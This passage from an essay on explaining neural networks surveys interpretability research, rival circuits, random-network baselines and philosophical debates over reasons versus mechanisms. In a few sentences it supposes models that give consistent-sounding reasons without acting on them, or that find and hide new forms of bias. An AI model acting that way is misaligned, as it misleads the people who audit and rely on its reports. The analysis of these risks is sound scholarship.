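"At least one input" is a weak conclusion, since most people would accept an explanation that was wrong about one form in a million. The counting argument gives a stronger result for rules chosen at random. If the form has 20 yes/no questions, then for almost every rule, any explanation shorter than about 180,000 bits gets at least a quarter of the forms wrong. Rao claims the same error rate for explanations nearly as long as the full list, but that can't be right, because an explanation could list the correct answers for 60 percent of the forms and give whichever answer is more common among the rest for all of those. It would be wrong about 20 percent of the forms at most.

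Rao also concludes that regulators cannot have unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations that people understand, and negligible error together. But the proof measures error by the worst case over all inputs, so a single bad prediction is enough to violate the last condition. The conclusion need not hold for a regulator who cares about how often an explanation is wrong.

The theorems rest on two other assumptions. The first is that an explanation is itself a function that predicts the network's output for every input, so the theorems do not apply to explanations such as "You would have got the loan if you had missed no payments." The second is that short programs are easy to understand. The training code for a network that learns Go by playing against itself is a counterexample. If the random numbers used in training are fixed, the code describes the finished network exactly and is much shorter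 than its list of weights, yet nobody can tell from the code why the network prefers one move to another. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, make a similar point about zip files, which are shorter than the originals but no easier to understand. They think of an explanation as a compression that helps someone understand.

### Why trained networks are not arbitrary rules

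The best reply to the compression argument is that nobody trains a network on an arbitrary rule. The bank's network learned from real borrowers, and borrowers who differ in one small respect usually present similar risks. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue more generally that the world contains regularities, which is why a physicist can replace a long list of a pendulum's positions with one equation and a starting point. Training data contain these regularities too, and a network can handle new cases well only to the extent that it has learned them. The function it computes should therefore be far more compressible than a random list.

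A result from Rao supports the same conclusion. One way to approximate a smooth function is to divide the input space into cells and give each cell one value. With ten ranges per input, three inputs need 1,000 cells and 20 inputs need 10²⁰. But real data usually occupy a small part of the space. If data with 1,000 inputs lie close to a ten-dimensional surface, the number of cells grows with the tenth power of the precision instead of the thousandth. Ten ranges in each of the ten dimensions still make ten billion cells, so a function can be vastly simpler than a random one and still be much too complicated for anyone to read.

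Language models are also hard to explain completely because much of what they learn consists of separate facts. No general rule gives both Austin as the capital of Texas and Sacramento as the capital of California, so a complete explanation would have to list both facts. The list would be long, but a person could look up and understand any entry, as in an encyclopedia.

A network would be even harder to explain if it relied on regularities that people have no concepts for. Ayonrinde and Jaburi use the name "Principle of Explanatory Optimism" for the assumption that people can understand the algorithms of networks that generalise. They present it as a conjecture and argue that mechanistic interpretability is intractable without it. The circuits found so far are only weak evidence for it, because researchers mostly publish the ones they managed to understand.

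### Two circuits for the same rule

A short and accurate explanation can still have rivals. Suppose two people apply for a joint loan, and the bank's system flags the application if exactly one of them has signed. Call the signatures A and B. The system could check whether at least one person signed and whether both did:

(A or B) and not (A and B)

Or it could check whether either person signed without the other:

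(A and not B) or (B and not A)

| Who signed | "At least one" | "Both" | "A without B" | "B without A" | Flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A only | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| B only | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The two circuits always agree on whether to flag an application, so nobody could tell them apart by submitting applications. Disabling the "both" step could distinguish them, because a system that uses that step will start to flag applications with two signatures.

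In a real network, however, it may be unclear which step a neuron performs. A neuron that adds A and B has an activation of 0 for no signatures, 1 for one and 2 for two. It detects "at least one" if a researcher counts anything above 0.5 as a "yes", but "both" if the threshold is 1.5. Researchers call an explanation non-identifiable when incompatible alternatives also meet their standards of evidence.

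In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Méloux, Portet and colleagues counted the alternative explanations for networks small enough to search exhaustively. One network had two hidden layers of three units each and computed the "exactly one" rule. They found 85 parts of this network that each still computed the rule perfectly when everything else was removed. For each part, they found an average of about 536 consistent ways to interpret every neuron as a logical step such as "and" or "or".

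They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two candidate algorithms and looking for neurons that behaved like each algorithm's steps. They tested whether swaps like the one from Texas to California changed the output as the algorithm predicted. Both algorithms passed perfectly, with a total of 159 different ways of matching neurons to steps.

These totals somewhat exaggerate the disagreement, because Méloux and colleagues count the same algorithm in different neurons as a separate explanation. But two different algorithms passed a strict causal test in one tiny network. When the researchers widened the hidden layers from two units to five, the median number of interpretations found by starting from parts of the network rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. They also found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers of a larger network that distinguished handwritten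 zeros from ones.

However, the number of explanations fell when Méloux and colleagues trained one network to compute several rules at once, up to four. A network with more to do probably has less spare capacity for alternative routes. A large language model has far more to do than these networks but also far more units, so it is hard to guess from this result how many rival explanations it would have. Méloux and colleagues accept that their networks differ drastically from language models, but think anyone who expects the problem to disappear at larger scales should show why.

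The paper also discusses whether it matters that more than one explanation can fit the same network. Physicists have two formulations of classical mechanics, the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian, which use different quantities but make the same predictions, so they use whichever is convenient. Likewise, a bank can use any explanation that predicts correctly if it only wants to know which applications its system will flag, but to change the system it has to know whether there is a "both" step to change. It can't settle this by choosing the simplest explanation, because simplicity did not single one out in these experiments.

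### Explanations of random networks

Researchers sometimes find an explanation where there is nothing to explain. In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis identified places in its brain whose activity predicted the emotions in the pictures. The analysis had tested a great many places without correcting for matches that occur by chance.

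*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability has the same problem in a more stubborn form. The random-weights test that some saliency maps failed also catches out other methods. Researchers have found apparently meaningful sparse-autoencoder features, and even causal explanations, in networks with random weights. The paper therefore proposes to apply each method both to the trained network and to many random copies of it, and to calculate

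p = (1 + number of random copies that score at least as well) / (1 + number of random copies)

With 100 copies, the smallest possible value is 1/101, or about 0.01. A small value means random weights would rarely produce such a good result.

The paper applies this test to probes. Probes on every layer of the language network BERT were much better than chance at telling whether a film review was positive, but in no layer were they significantly better than probes on 100 random copies of the network. For parts of speech, such as nouns and verbs, probes were significantly better than those on the random copies only in the middle layers.

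A random network can do this well because it still turns different words into different activations. A probe can learn that the activations produced by "dreadful" go with bad reviews, even though the network has merely passed the words along. The trained layers may still contain the information, but a comparison with guessing also counts information that was already in the text as the network's contribution.

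The result for the model Pythia-160m was more encouraging. Probes were used to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names. The numbers that represent the words before the first layer already explained about 45 percent of the variation, and about 38 percent was still explained after the data had passed through layers with random weights. The trained layers did slightly better than the random ones, and by the end the difference was statistically significant. The model seems to compute something about geography, but much less than the probe's raw score suggests.

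*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls the random-network test a low bar. A method that passes has detected something the network learned in training, but its explanation can still be wrong. Probes and sparse autoencoders suffer mainly from underspecification, where many explanations fit the data equally well. Allowing only simple explanations helps. Interventions suffer mainly from overdetermination, where several parts of the network are each enough to produce the behaviour. If either of two units can cause a refusal, disabling one changes nothing, and a researcher may wrongly conclude that it plays no part. The remedy is to try more varied interventions, such as disabling both. If incompatible explanations still remain, the paper recommends reporting all of them.

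### A test on a microprocessor

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tested methods of explanation on a system that engineers already understood completely. Many neuroscientists believe that larger datasets and better analysis will reveal how the brain processes information, but they couldn't check the resulting insights, because nobody knows how the brain actually does it. Jonas and Kording therefore applied popular neuroscience methods to a classic microprocessor, on which they could perform any experiment. The methods found patterns in the data but did not recover how the chip organises its processing.

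Suppose a researcher disables one transistor, and one video game stops working while the others still run. The researcher might call it the transistor for that game, when it actually helps to add numbers in a way that the other games never need.

This warning applies to neural networks because interpretability researchers also disable parts and watch what fails. The study also shows that complete access to a system does not guarantee understanding, as Lillicrap and Kording argued about a network's weights. But the failure is weak evidence about whether today's methods work on networks. Engineers designed the chip as a hierarchy of gates, adders and registers, so there was a definite plan to recover. A trained network may have no such plan, which could make it harder to explain. But interpretability researchers have tools designed for networks, such as attribution graphs, that neuroscientists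 had no reason to develop. A fairer test would apply these tools to a network with a known circuit, like the toy model in which a transcoder replaced a chain of steps with a shortcut.

### The cost of finding an explanation

Even when a good explanation exists, finding it can take too long. A network with 50 units has about a quadrillion subsets of units. A computer that tested a billion subsets per second would finish in 13 days, but with 100 units it would need about 40 trillion years. Méloux and colleagues therefore used tiny networks, and even then they had to leave out the largest circuits when they compared many networks.

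A cleverer method might not have to check every subset. However, Méloux and colleagues cite research by Federico Adolfi, Martina Vilas and Todd Wareham on the computational hardness of such searches, and suggest that mechanistic interpretability may have fundamental limits. Hardness results usually concern the worst case, meaning that, under standard assumptions, no method is fast on every possible network. For example, a network could in principle implement a modern cipher with a secret key. The cipher and key would explain its behaviour briefly and exactly, but nobody could find the key in a reasonable time.

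Ordinary training is very unlikely to produce a cipher. Finding the shortest delivery route is also hard in the worst case, but delivery companies find good routes every day. Interpretability researchers similarly use shortcuts, such as measuring the effect of one component at a time, so that doubling the number of components only doubles the number of measurements. These shortcuts can miss components that substitute for each other, and they don't guarantee that the circuit found is the smallest or the only one. Worst-case proofs can't show how hard typical trained networks are to explain, so researchers have to find out by experiment.

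Researchers who look for a short explanation of a network and find none cannot conclude that there isn't one, because no general procedure can find the shortest description of every function (Kolmogorov complexity is uncomputable).

### Levels and purposes

Biologists face most of these difficulties and still explain a great deal. Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, argue that researchers should study complex AI systems as biologists study organisms, by working out which parts matter, what each does and how they work together. They contrast this with most of XAI, where researchers choose a method to answer a particular person's question in a particular context. They accept that such methods can explain individual outputs, but deny that the results add up to an understanding of the whole system, which they think safety requires.

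One of their examples is CLIP, a network trained to predict which text accompanied a picture on the internet. If someone stuck a label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP classified the apple as a phone. Ordinary reliability tests had not revealed this problem. A saliency map that highlighted the label would have shown that the label mattered, but not why. Researchers who studied the network's internals found neurons that responded both to pictures of a thing and to its written name, which made the mistake easy to explain and to predict in new cases.

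This is a good argument for looking inside networks, but a weaker one for explaining them as a whole, because one fact about CLIP, at the right level of detail, was enough to understand the mistake.

Biology has no single right level of explanation. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) points out that life scientists study ecosystems, organisms, organs, cells and molecules, and that a part at one level is often a whole mechanism at the next level down. One neuroscientist may treat the firing of a neuron as a simple event, while another explains it by the opening and closing of channels in the cell's membrane, and both accounts are equally mechanistic. Williams and colleagues conclude that researchers should judge a way of dividing up a neural network by how well it helps them understand, predict and change the network, and should not expect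 to find one true division.

This partly resolves the problem of rival explanations. "The model works out the state and then its capital" and a list of the neurons involved are compatible explanations of the same answer, because they describe it at different levels. The problem remains for the two circuits for "exactly one", which describe the same behaviour at the same level but give different steps. Méloux and colleagues deliberately compared only explanations at the same level.

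It also weakens the compression argument, which is about explanations that have to be right for every input. Rao recommends that regulators set separate requirements for each purpose, with its own range of inputs, tolerable error and type of explanation. Suppose an applicant who filled in the form with 20 yes/no questions wants to know how she could get the loan by changing at most two answers. There are only 210 alternatives, so the bank can run the network on all of them and give her a short, complete and true answer, even if the network's rule is otherwise as complicated as a random list.

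An auditor can similarly test whether the network's decision ever depends on one of the answers, such as whether the applicant lives in a certain district. There are 524,288 ways to answer the other 19 questions, and a computer can run each of them with both answers about the district. If changing the district answer never changes the decision, the auditor can say so in one sentence, which completely answers an important question about the network.

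This approach works less well for a safety regulator who has to know that a language model will never help with an attack. There are too many possible prompts to test, and the dangerous behaviour might depend on the part of the network that nobody has explained. Kästner and Crook are right that this task calls for more general knowledge of how a system works. But the regulator does not need to know everything about the system if there is good evidence that the unexplained parts can't produce the behaviour. Getting that evidence may be the hardest part of the task.

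### Explanations by AI agents

If complete explanations are too long for people, AI agents might produce and read them instead. In Goodfire's experiments, agents have already written short descriptions of neurons. Future agents might describe every part of a large network, test each description by intervening on the network, and answer people's questions about the results.

This would save people a huge amount of work, but it would not shorten the full explanation. According to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, empirical studies suggest that people can mentally simulate only models with a handful of interacting parts, so a larger explanation may be correct and still give them no insight. The agents would have to summarise, and a summary can be convincing but wrong, like the bank's letter about the applicant's debts. The agents are also neural networks, so people would be relying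 on one network they cannot explain to explain another.

That is less of a problem if people can check the agents' claims without trusting the agents. If an agent claims that a certain group of units detects missed payments, an engineer can test the claim by intervening on those units. The random-network test would also work on agents, since an agent that confidently explains a network with random weights is not ready to explain a trained one. Such checks would become more important as agents tried more hypotheses, because it would become more likely that one of them fit by chance.

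Whether people would then understand the network depends on how they use the answers. Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish believing a prediction because of its explanation from believing it because its source has been right before, as one might believe an oracle. The same distinction applies to agents that explain networks. An agent might tell an auditor that the network ignores the applicant's district. If the auditor follows the reason for this and checks it on examples, the auditor has understood something about the network. If the agent only reports that the network is safe, and the auditor accepts this because of the agent's good record, the auditor may be justified in relying on the network but understands it no better than before.

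Human experts already depend on one another in a similar way. No single engineer understands every part of an airliner, but each part usually has an engineer who understands it. If only AI agents had studied a network, there might be many parts of it that no person had ever understood.

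## Explaining people by reasons and networks by mechanisms

If a loan officer had refused the applicant, she would have asked for his reasons, not about his neurons. He might have told her that her debts already took 45 percent of her income and that he did not believe she could repay another loan. He would also have wanted the bank to get its money back, which is too obvious to mention. This belief and this desire explain the refusal. Knowing them, she could contest it by showing him that the figure is wrong or that she will finish paying for her car next month.

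People explain one another by reasons all the time without knowing anything about brains. An engineer who explains the bank's network talks about weights, activations and circuits instead. People and networks may need different kinds of explanation, or we may only be used to explaining them differently.

### Three ways to predict a decision

In *True Believers* (1981), the philosopher Daniel Dennett described three strategies for predicting what something will do, which he called stances.

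Someone who takes the physical stance predicts what a thing will do from what it consists of and the laws of physics. A cook does this when she predicts what will happen to a pot left on the burner. We can use the same stance to predict what a general anaesthetic would do to the loan officer, or what will happen to the bank's network when the computer overheats. In principle, physics might also predict every loan decision that the officer or the network makes, but nobody could do the calculation.

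Someone taking the design stance ignores a thing's physical details and assumes that it will do what it is designed to do. Almost anyone can predict when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it contains gears or chips. The prediction fails only if the clock breaks or someone tampers with it. Dennett also applies this stance to hearts and kidneys, and it works on parts of the loan officer's mind. For example, human short-term memory holds only a few things at once, so he will probably lose track of a file with thirty relevant facts. The bank's network exists to estimate repayment, so we can expect it to score a typical reliable borrower above a typical defaulter. More detailed predictions are harder, because nobody designed the network's workings the way a clockmaker designs a clock's.

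Someone who takes the intentional stance treats a thing as a rational agent. They work out what it ought to believe, given its situation, and what it ought to want, then predict that it will act on those beliefs to further those desires. Under Dennett's rules, they start by attributing to the agent all the truths that bear on its interests and that its experience has made available. They attribute a false belief only if they can explain how the agent came to hold it, for example by being lied to. They assume perfect rationality and revise downwards when necessary. The loan officer has read the file, so he believes that the applicant's debts take 45 percent of her income. He wants to avoid bad loans, so he will refuse.

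One could say that the network "believes" the applicant will default and "wants" to avoid bad loans. Dennett would not object in principle, since he describes a chess computer as not wanting to lose its rook, and even a thermostat as believing that the room is warm enough. He holds that anything whose behaviour is "reliably and voluminously predictable" from such descriptions has beliefs in the fullest sense, though he admitted that his arguments had persuaded few people.

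Even by his criterion, though, the intentional stance predicts much less of this network's behaviour than of the officer's. Suppose the applicant proves that her missed payments were the bank's clerical error. Anyone who regards the officer as rational will predict that he now disregards them. The same reasoning gives the wrong prediction for the network, because the form has no box for her proof and the score is 0.31 again. A language model that handled loan applications could take her letter into account, so the stance would predict far more of its behaviour.

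### Access to brains and access to networks

Researchers have much better access to the network than to the officer's brain. They can record every activation that the applicant's form produces. They can run the form again and get the same score if they fix any random numbers and use the same hardware and software. They can also change one activation, leave the rest alone, and see what happens to the score.

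Nobody can do this with the officer. Instruments record either a small sample of his neurons or the combined activity of very many. He cannot make the same decision twice from the same starting point, because he remembers making it the first time. Researchers can stimulate a region of a brain, but they cannot change only his belief about the applicant's debts.

This difference matters most when someone asks what the decision would have been if the application had been different. The bank can answer by running the network on a changed form, whereas the officer can only imagine a different file and guess. A researcher could send matched applications to a thousand officers and measure how much missed payments count on average, but that would not show what this officer would have done that morning.

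The applicant has other kinds of advantages in dealing with the officer. She has a body like his, so she knows what it is like to read a long file when tired. They share a culture, so she knows why a lender worries about debt. They also both hold people to the reasons they give, so if he tells her that 45 percent is too much, she can complain when he lends to her neighbour at 50.

In *Deflating Deflationism*, Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) accept that we have much more evidence of a mind in a person we meet face to face than in a chatbot, because the person acts as we do and has a body like ours. But they doubt that having a circulatory system bears, in principle, on whether something has a mind. They quote the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad, who remarked that we would not need to see a lifelong pen-pal to infer that he had a mind. That may be right, but a shared body could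 still help us guess what is in the mind. The applicant can use herself as a rough model of the officer by asking what she would conclude from the same file. She has no comparable reason to expect this to work on a network.

### The illusion of understanding people

People who use themselves as a model may also think they understand others better than they do. *The Human Black-Box* (Bonezzi, Ostinelli and Melzner, 2022) begins with the case of Eric Loomis, who pleaded guilty in 2013 to driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. He was sentenced to six years, a length based partly on an algorithm that rated him a high risk to reoffend. Loomis appealed because the algorithm was proprietary, so he could not find out how it had judged him. Bonezzi and colleagues point out that judges also estimate such risks without explaining how, and that this seems to bother people less.

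They suspected that people only think they understand the judge, and tested this with a method from research on the "illusion of explanatory depth". People tend to think they know how everyday devices work, but become less confident when asked to explain one in detail.

In three online experiments with about 400 participants each, people read about a parole decision, a recruiter's review of a video interview, or the diagnosis of osteoarthritis from a scan. Half read that a person made the judgment and half that an algorithm did. Everyone rated how well they understood the process, from 1 (not at all) to 7 (completely), and tried to explain it in detail, writing "GAP" wherever they could not. Some gave the rating before writing the explanation and others after.

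| Decision-maker | Average rating before explaining | Average rating after explaining | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | 5.35 | 3.22 | 2.13 |
| Parole algorithm | 3.96 | 3.03 | 0.93 |
| Recruiter | 5.92 | 3.74 | 2.18 |
| Recruitment algorithm | 4.15 | 2.94 | 1.21 |
| Radiologist | 4.69 | 2.94 | 1.75 |
| Diagnostic algorithm | 3.17 | 2.61 | 0.56 |

Participants overestimated their understanding of both the human and the algorithm, but more so for the human. Most of the gap between the two disappeared once participants had tried to explain the process.

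Another experiment, with 400 people, tested the cause. Some participants read that ordinary people find it easy to judge a defendant's risk of reoffending, and the others read that people find it very hard. This changed how well participants thought they could do it. It also changed how well they initially felt they understood a judge, which they rated at 4.64 if they had read that the task was easy and 3.76 if they had read that it was hard. The two groups' ratings for an algorithm were almost identical, at 3.96 and 3.99. Participants' ratings of how well they understood their own judgment also correlated more closely with their ratings for the judge (0.76) than with those for the algorithm (0.48). They seem to have projected their own way of deciding onto the judge.

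If so, the illusion should shrink when people think about how they differ from the decision-maker. In a further experiment with 400 people, some participants first wrote about what made them different from a radiologist. They rated their understanding of the radiologist at 3.25, compared with 4.17 for those who had not done this exercise. After participants tried to explain the diagnosis, the ratings fell by 0.36 in the first group and 1.06 in the second. The exercise had no significant effect on the illusion about an algorithm.

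These are good experiments. They found the same pattern in three settings and tested the proposed cause in two separate ways. Bonezzi and colleagues say that projection is only part of the cause, and that their results apply to people who have no information about how the decision-maker works. The experiments also measured how well people felt they understood a process, not how well they could predict its results. Someone who cannot describe how a judge weighs the evidence may still predict correctly that the judge will be harsher on a defendant with three previous convictions. People make this kind of prediction when they take the intentional stance, and the experiments do not show that it fails.

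These experiments did not test algorithms that talk. People may well project more onto a chatbot that writes like a person, and so form the same illusion about it.

### The argument against a double standard

If people overestimate how well they understand one another, they may be demanding more of machines than of people for no good reason. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, argue that they are. One of their targets is a 2018 report by a committee of the British House of Lords, which opposed using any AI system with a substantial effect on someone's life unless it could fully explain its decisions. Their argument has roughly four premises:

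1. Human decision-makers cannot reveal the processes that produce their decisions. They can only give reasons.
2. People are right to accept such reasons, even for important decisions.
3. Machines can supply explanations of the same kind that are at least as reliable.
4. How much explanation a decision requires depends on what is at stake, and not on whether a person or a machine makes it.

So nobody should require an explanation of a machine's internal workings when a person in the same job would only have to give reasons. Zerilli and colleagues think there should be a right to an explanation, but that the explanations should be like those of the intentional stance.

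The premise about human decision-makers is largely true. Psychologists have often found that people misreport what influenced them. Zerilli and colleagues add that a judge who has already settled on a fair outcome may search for a precedent to justify it, and that a loan officer may simply like a well-dressed applicant. But people may still report their reasons correctly in many cases, so this evidence doesn't rule out that some human decisions are more transparent than a machine's.

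It is less clear that people are right to accept the reasons. Institutions rarely rely on an official's word alone. They also use appeals, committees and supervisors. Zerilli and colleagues reply that appeals are narrow and that groups can accept empty justifications. They cite an experiment in which people queuing for a photocopier were more willing to let someone go first if the person added "because I have to make copies". They concede that a queue differs from a committee. But an inconsistency between the standards for people and machines doesn't show which standard is wrong. If human reasons are as poor as Zerilli and colleagues suggest, one could equally conclude that officials should have to explain more. For instance, a bank could give its loan officers matched applications and compare their decisions with the reasons they give.

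Zerilli and colleagues borrow four kinds of explanation from research on car insurance to show that machines can explain their decisions as people do. A company could list how strongly each factor affected a driver's premium, give statistics about similar drivers, describe one similar customer, or tell the driver what would have changed the result, such as driving less at night. The last kind is often better than any explanation a person could give, because the company can check it by running the model again. The list of factors is more doubtful, because attribution methods did badly at predicting the effect of a change.

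Some philosophers object that these explanations do not work for every network. Suppose an image classifier decides whether a picture contains a dog, and its decision depends on a quantity such as

x₁⁷ × (1/x₂³) × x₄ × ∛x₅

where each x is the colour value of one pixel. It may be true that the answer would have been different if one pixel had been blue. But nobody knows what belief about dogs this corresponds to, and the same pixel may make no difference in the next picture. By Dennett's criterion, there is then no belief to ascribe, because ascribing one predicts nothing. These philosophers conclude that people have to explain such a network by its design, which means holding it to a different standard from a person.

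The objection is sound for some networks but not for the bank's, whose inputs are things like income and missed payments. Its conclusion is also too strong, because if nobody can say what the quantity means, copying out the formula describes the design without making anyone understand it. A network can also move out of this category as research improves. For example, Claude's activations once looked just as meaningless, but researchers found that some of them represent Texas.

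### Reasons to ask more of machines

The remaining premise is that the standard should depend only on the stakes. The philosophers who raise the objection about dogs have a second argument that bears on it, about the crash of Lion Air Flight 610, a Boeing 737 Max, which killed 189 people. An automatic system that adjusted the aircraft's angle relied on a single sensor, and when that sensor failed, the system pushed the nose down. From the intentional stance, the system "believed" that the nose was too high and acted sensibly. That explanation is useless to an engineer who wants to prevent another crash, because the mistake was to rely on one sensor, and the intentional stance leaves out such details.

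People sometimes need this kind of explanation too. If a man shouts obscenities because of a neurological disorder, explaining this by his desires would be misleading. But doctors often cannot find the fault in a brain or repair it, whereas engineers can inspect a machine and redesign it. Engineers are also responsible for a machine's design in a way that nobody is responsible for a person's. If decisions should be as transparent as is reasonably feasible, and more is feasible with machines, then people should expect more transparency from machines.

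This is a good argument, and it reverses the usual complaint that machines are more opaque than people. A bank can keep records, rerun disputed applications, and test whether changing a name or postcode changes the decision, but no one can feasibly give a complete and readable account of a large network's internals, so the argument does not support a rule that requires one.

Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, attacks the premise differently. He is willing to grant that machines are as transparent as people, but argues that what matters is what the hidden part might contain. Human minds are opaque in much the same way everywhere, and people have lived with them for a very long time, whereas AI systems change quickly and differ in their data, design and goals. He mentions the fear that an AI system might follow its instructions by turning the universe into paper clips,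 which no person would choose to do. His more ordinary example is that a machine might not only copy human racism but find new forms of it and new ways to hide them, in which case a plausible list of reasons would make matters worse.

Even if one doesn't worry about paper clips, the unfamiliar ways a new kind of decision-maker can fail are enough to justify inspecting it more closely. Banks know from long experience how loan officers go wrong and have procedures for dealing with it. They had no such experience with a classifier that would mistake an apple for a phone because of a label stuck on it. Hill goes too far when he describes human opacity as safe, since people with hidden motives have done terrible things, but familiar dangers are easier to guard against.

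Scale is another argument for holding networks to a higher standard than people. A bank's 200 loan officers have somewhat different prejudices, so an applicant whom one of them dislikes can try another. If one network decides every application, she gets the same answer at every branch. Zerilli and colleagues reply that a supreme court also binds a whole country, and that anyone whose decisions affect more people should meet a higher standard. Their reply is consistent, but it grants their opponents much of what they want, because a bank's network will usually decide far more cases than any one of its officers.

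Zerilli and colleagues accept one exception. They think a double standard would probably be justified if machines became much more accurate and less biased than people, since there would be little point in using machines that were no better.

### Reasons as commitments

Another reply to the argument is that giving a reason changes what a person does next. Suppose the loan officer refuses the applicant because he dislikes her manner, but sincerely tells her that he never lends to people whose debts exceed 40 percent of their income. This explanation is false, but it gives him a motive to refuse the next applicant, whose debts are 43 percent of income, because his colleagues will think him unreliable if he breaks his own rule. His false explanation of the first refusal then becomes a real cause of the second. Some philosophers call this "mindshaping".

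Dennett noticed a similar effect with desires. To get what we want, we often have to ask for something more specific than we had in mind, and once we have asked, we acquire an interest in getting exactly that. He imagines a customer who asks for some baked beans and a waiter who asks how many, so that the customer has to choose a number he hadn't had in mind.

A post-hoc explanation of a network does not make the network behave as the explanation describes. Suppose a network predicts who will reoffend mainly from ethnicity, and a separate program attributes its predictions to age, because age and ethnicity are correlated in the data. The explanation will predict the network's output fairly well but will be wrong about the cause, and it will stay wrong until a person notices. Someone used to human explanations may trust it anyway, because they assume that whoever gives a reason will try to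 live up to it.

This is a real difference between people and common explanation methods, but it is little help to the applicant the officer refused on Monday. She asked why he refused her, and his later consistency does not make his answer true. That consistency could even harm others if he now refuses people with debts of 43 percent who would have repaid.

The evidence that people act consistently with the reasons they give is also mixed. In some experiments, researchers tricked people into defending a choice they had never made, and those people later preferred that choice. This supports the idea that stated reasons shape behaviour. The fact that people seldom accuse one another of inconsistency is weaker evidence that they are usually consistent, because contradictions can go unnoticed. Each applicant sees only her own file, so an officer could contradict himself every week without anyone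 knowing.

The difference also does not apply to all machines. If the bank uses an interpretable model that refuses everyone with debts above 40 percent, the stated reason determines every decision, and the model applies it more strictly than any officer. The argument counts against explanations that do not influence the decision, whether a person or a machine makes it.

Language models complicate the comparison because the same network writes the reasons and makes the decision. Each word a model writes becomes part of the input for the next. If it writes that debts above 40 percent rule out a loan, that sentence can affect how it assesses a second applicant in the same conversation. Gurnee and colleagues' experiments are consistent with this. Interfering with Claude's internal representations harmed its mathematics much less when it could write out its working.

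However, the commitment normally ends with the conversation. The next conversation begins with the same weights and without the sentence, unless the company has stored it. An officer who treated the same debt ratio as decisive in one file and minor in the next, as a model did in Arcuschin and colleagues' experiment, would have to explain the difference to his coworkers. A company could create similar pressure by comparing a model's reasons across thousands of applications and training it to be consistent, but the model could learn to give consistent reasons without acting on them, so the company would also have to check its decisions.

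### Whether reasons and mechanisms compete

Even a complete description of the events in the officer's brain as he read the file would not show that he had no reason for refusing. He could have read the file on paper or on a screen, before or after lunch, and the events in his brain would have been different each time. In every case he would have learned that the debts were high, and he would have refused. A description of his neurons on one morning would leave out this regularity.

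Dennett compares an Earthling, who predicts what people will do from their beliefs and desires, with a Martian, who charts the physical path of everything involved. To anyone without the Earthling's intentional stance, these repeated correct predictions would seem miraculous. In a passage reproduced in Lancaster University's *The intentional stance*, he explains that human affairs contain patterns that persist by "absorbing physical perturbations", and that talk of beliefs and desires describes these patterns. Both accounts can be true because they answer different questions.

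The same holds for a language model. If it gives Austin as the capital of Texas in English, in French and in the middle of a riddle, then "it knows the capital of Texas" describes a pattern that many different sets of activations share. The attribution graph for the Dallas prompt explains how the model produced the answer on one occasion. The model can know the capital even though it only multiplies numbers, just as the officer can have beliefs even though his brain is made of neurons.

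Grzankowski and colleagues, two of whom work at Google, examine two ways of arguing that language models have no mental states. One is to explain a model's behaviour by its causal history and conclude that there is nothing left for beliefs to explain. The other is to show that its abilities break down when a task changes slightly. They find neither decisive. Language models used to miscount the letter "r" in "strawberry", for example, but a model may receive the word as three chunks, "str", "aw" and "berry", so this resembles poor eyesight more than poor reasoning. People also have odd lapses, and many answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, although the Ark was Noah's. Grzankowski and colleagues conclude that it can be reasonable to ascribe knowledge, beliefs and desires to language models, as long as these words imply little about what goes on inside.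 They urge much more caution about conscious experience.

A mechanism does not automatically refute a mental explanation, but it can when the two lead to different predictions. If the officer refused the applicant because he thought her debts were too high, he would have approved her if her debts had been lower. If he would have refused anyone from her postcode, the explanation is false, and establishing this does not require a brain scan.

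With a language model, the mechanism can provide evidence for or against a mental explanation. Suppose a chatbot refuses to explain how to kill a process on a computer, and its makers say that it recognised a dangerous request. If they are right, it should refuse dangerous requests that are worded differently and answer harmless ones that contain "kill". If researchers find that a few features for violent words cause the refusal, and that suppressing them makes the model answer, they have good reason to expect it to fail both tests. The mental explanation of the Dallas answer did much better, because it correctly predicted what would happen when researchers swapped Texas for California.

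## How well people and models explain themselves

A user who wants to know why a chatbot refused a request will usually ask the chatbot, just as a loan applicant would ask the loan officer. Both the chatbot and the officer might give a convincing answer without any access to what caused the decision. Psychologists have tested whether people do this by changing something that affects their choice and then asking them to explain it. AI researchers now run similar experiments on language models.

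### Influences that go unmentioned

In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) describe posing as consumer researchers and asking 52 passers-by which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best. People chose the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most. Nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice, and nearly everyone denied that it had mattered when asked directly.

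Nisbett and Wilson think that people infer plausible causes for such choices rather than observe the actual ones. The best evidence comes from an experiment in which 152 students read a scene from a novel about a drunken mother who accidentally drowns her baby. Leaving out a description of the baby's messy crib in some versions made no measurable difference to how moving the students found the scene. Yet 86 percent of those who had read the description said that it had added to the impact. The other students, shown the description afterwards, predicted much the same effect. Because the two groups' answers were so similar, the students who had read the description were probably guessing too.

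A guess can still be right. If the loan officer refuses someone because of her debts, he will probably say so, since debts are an obvious reason to refuse a loan. He is more likely to be wrong about his reasons if her accent influenced him.

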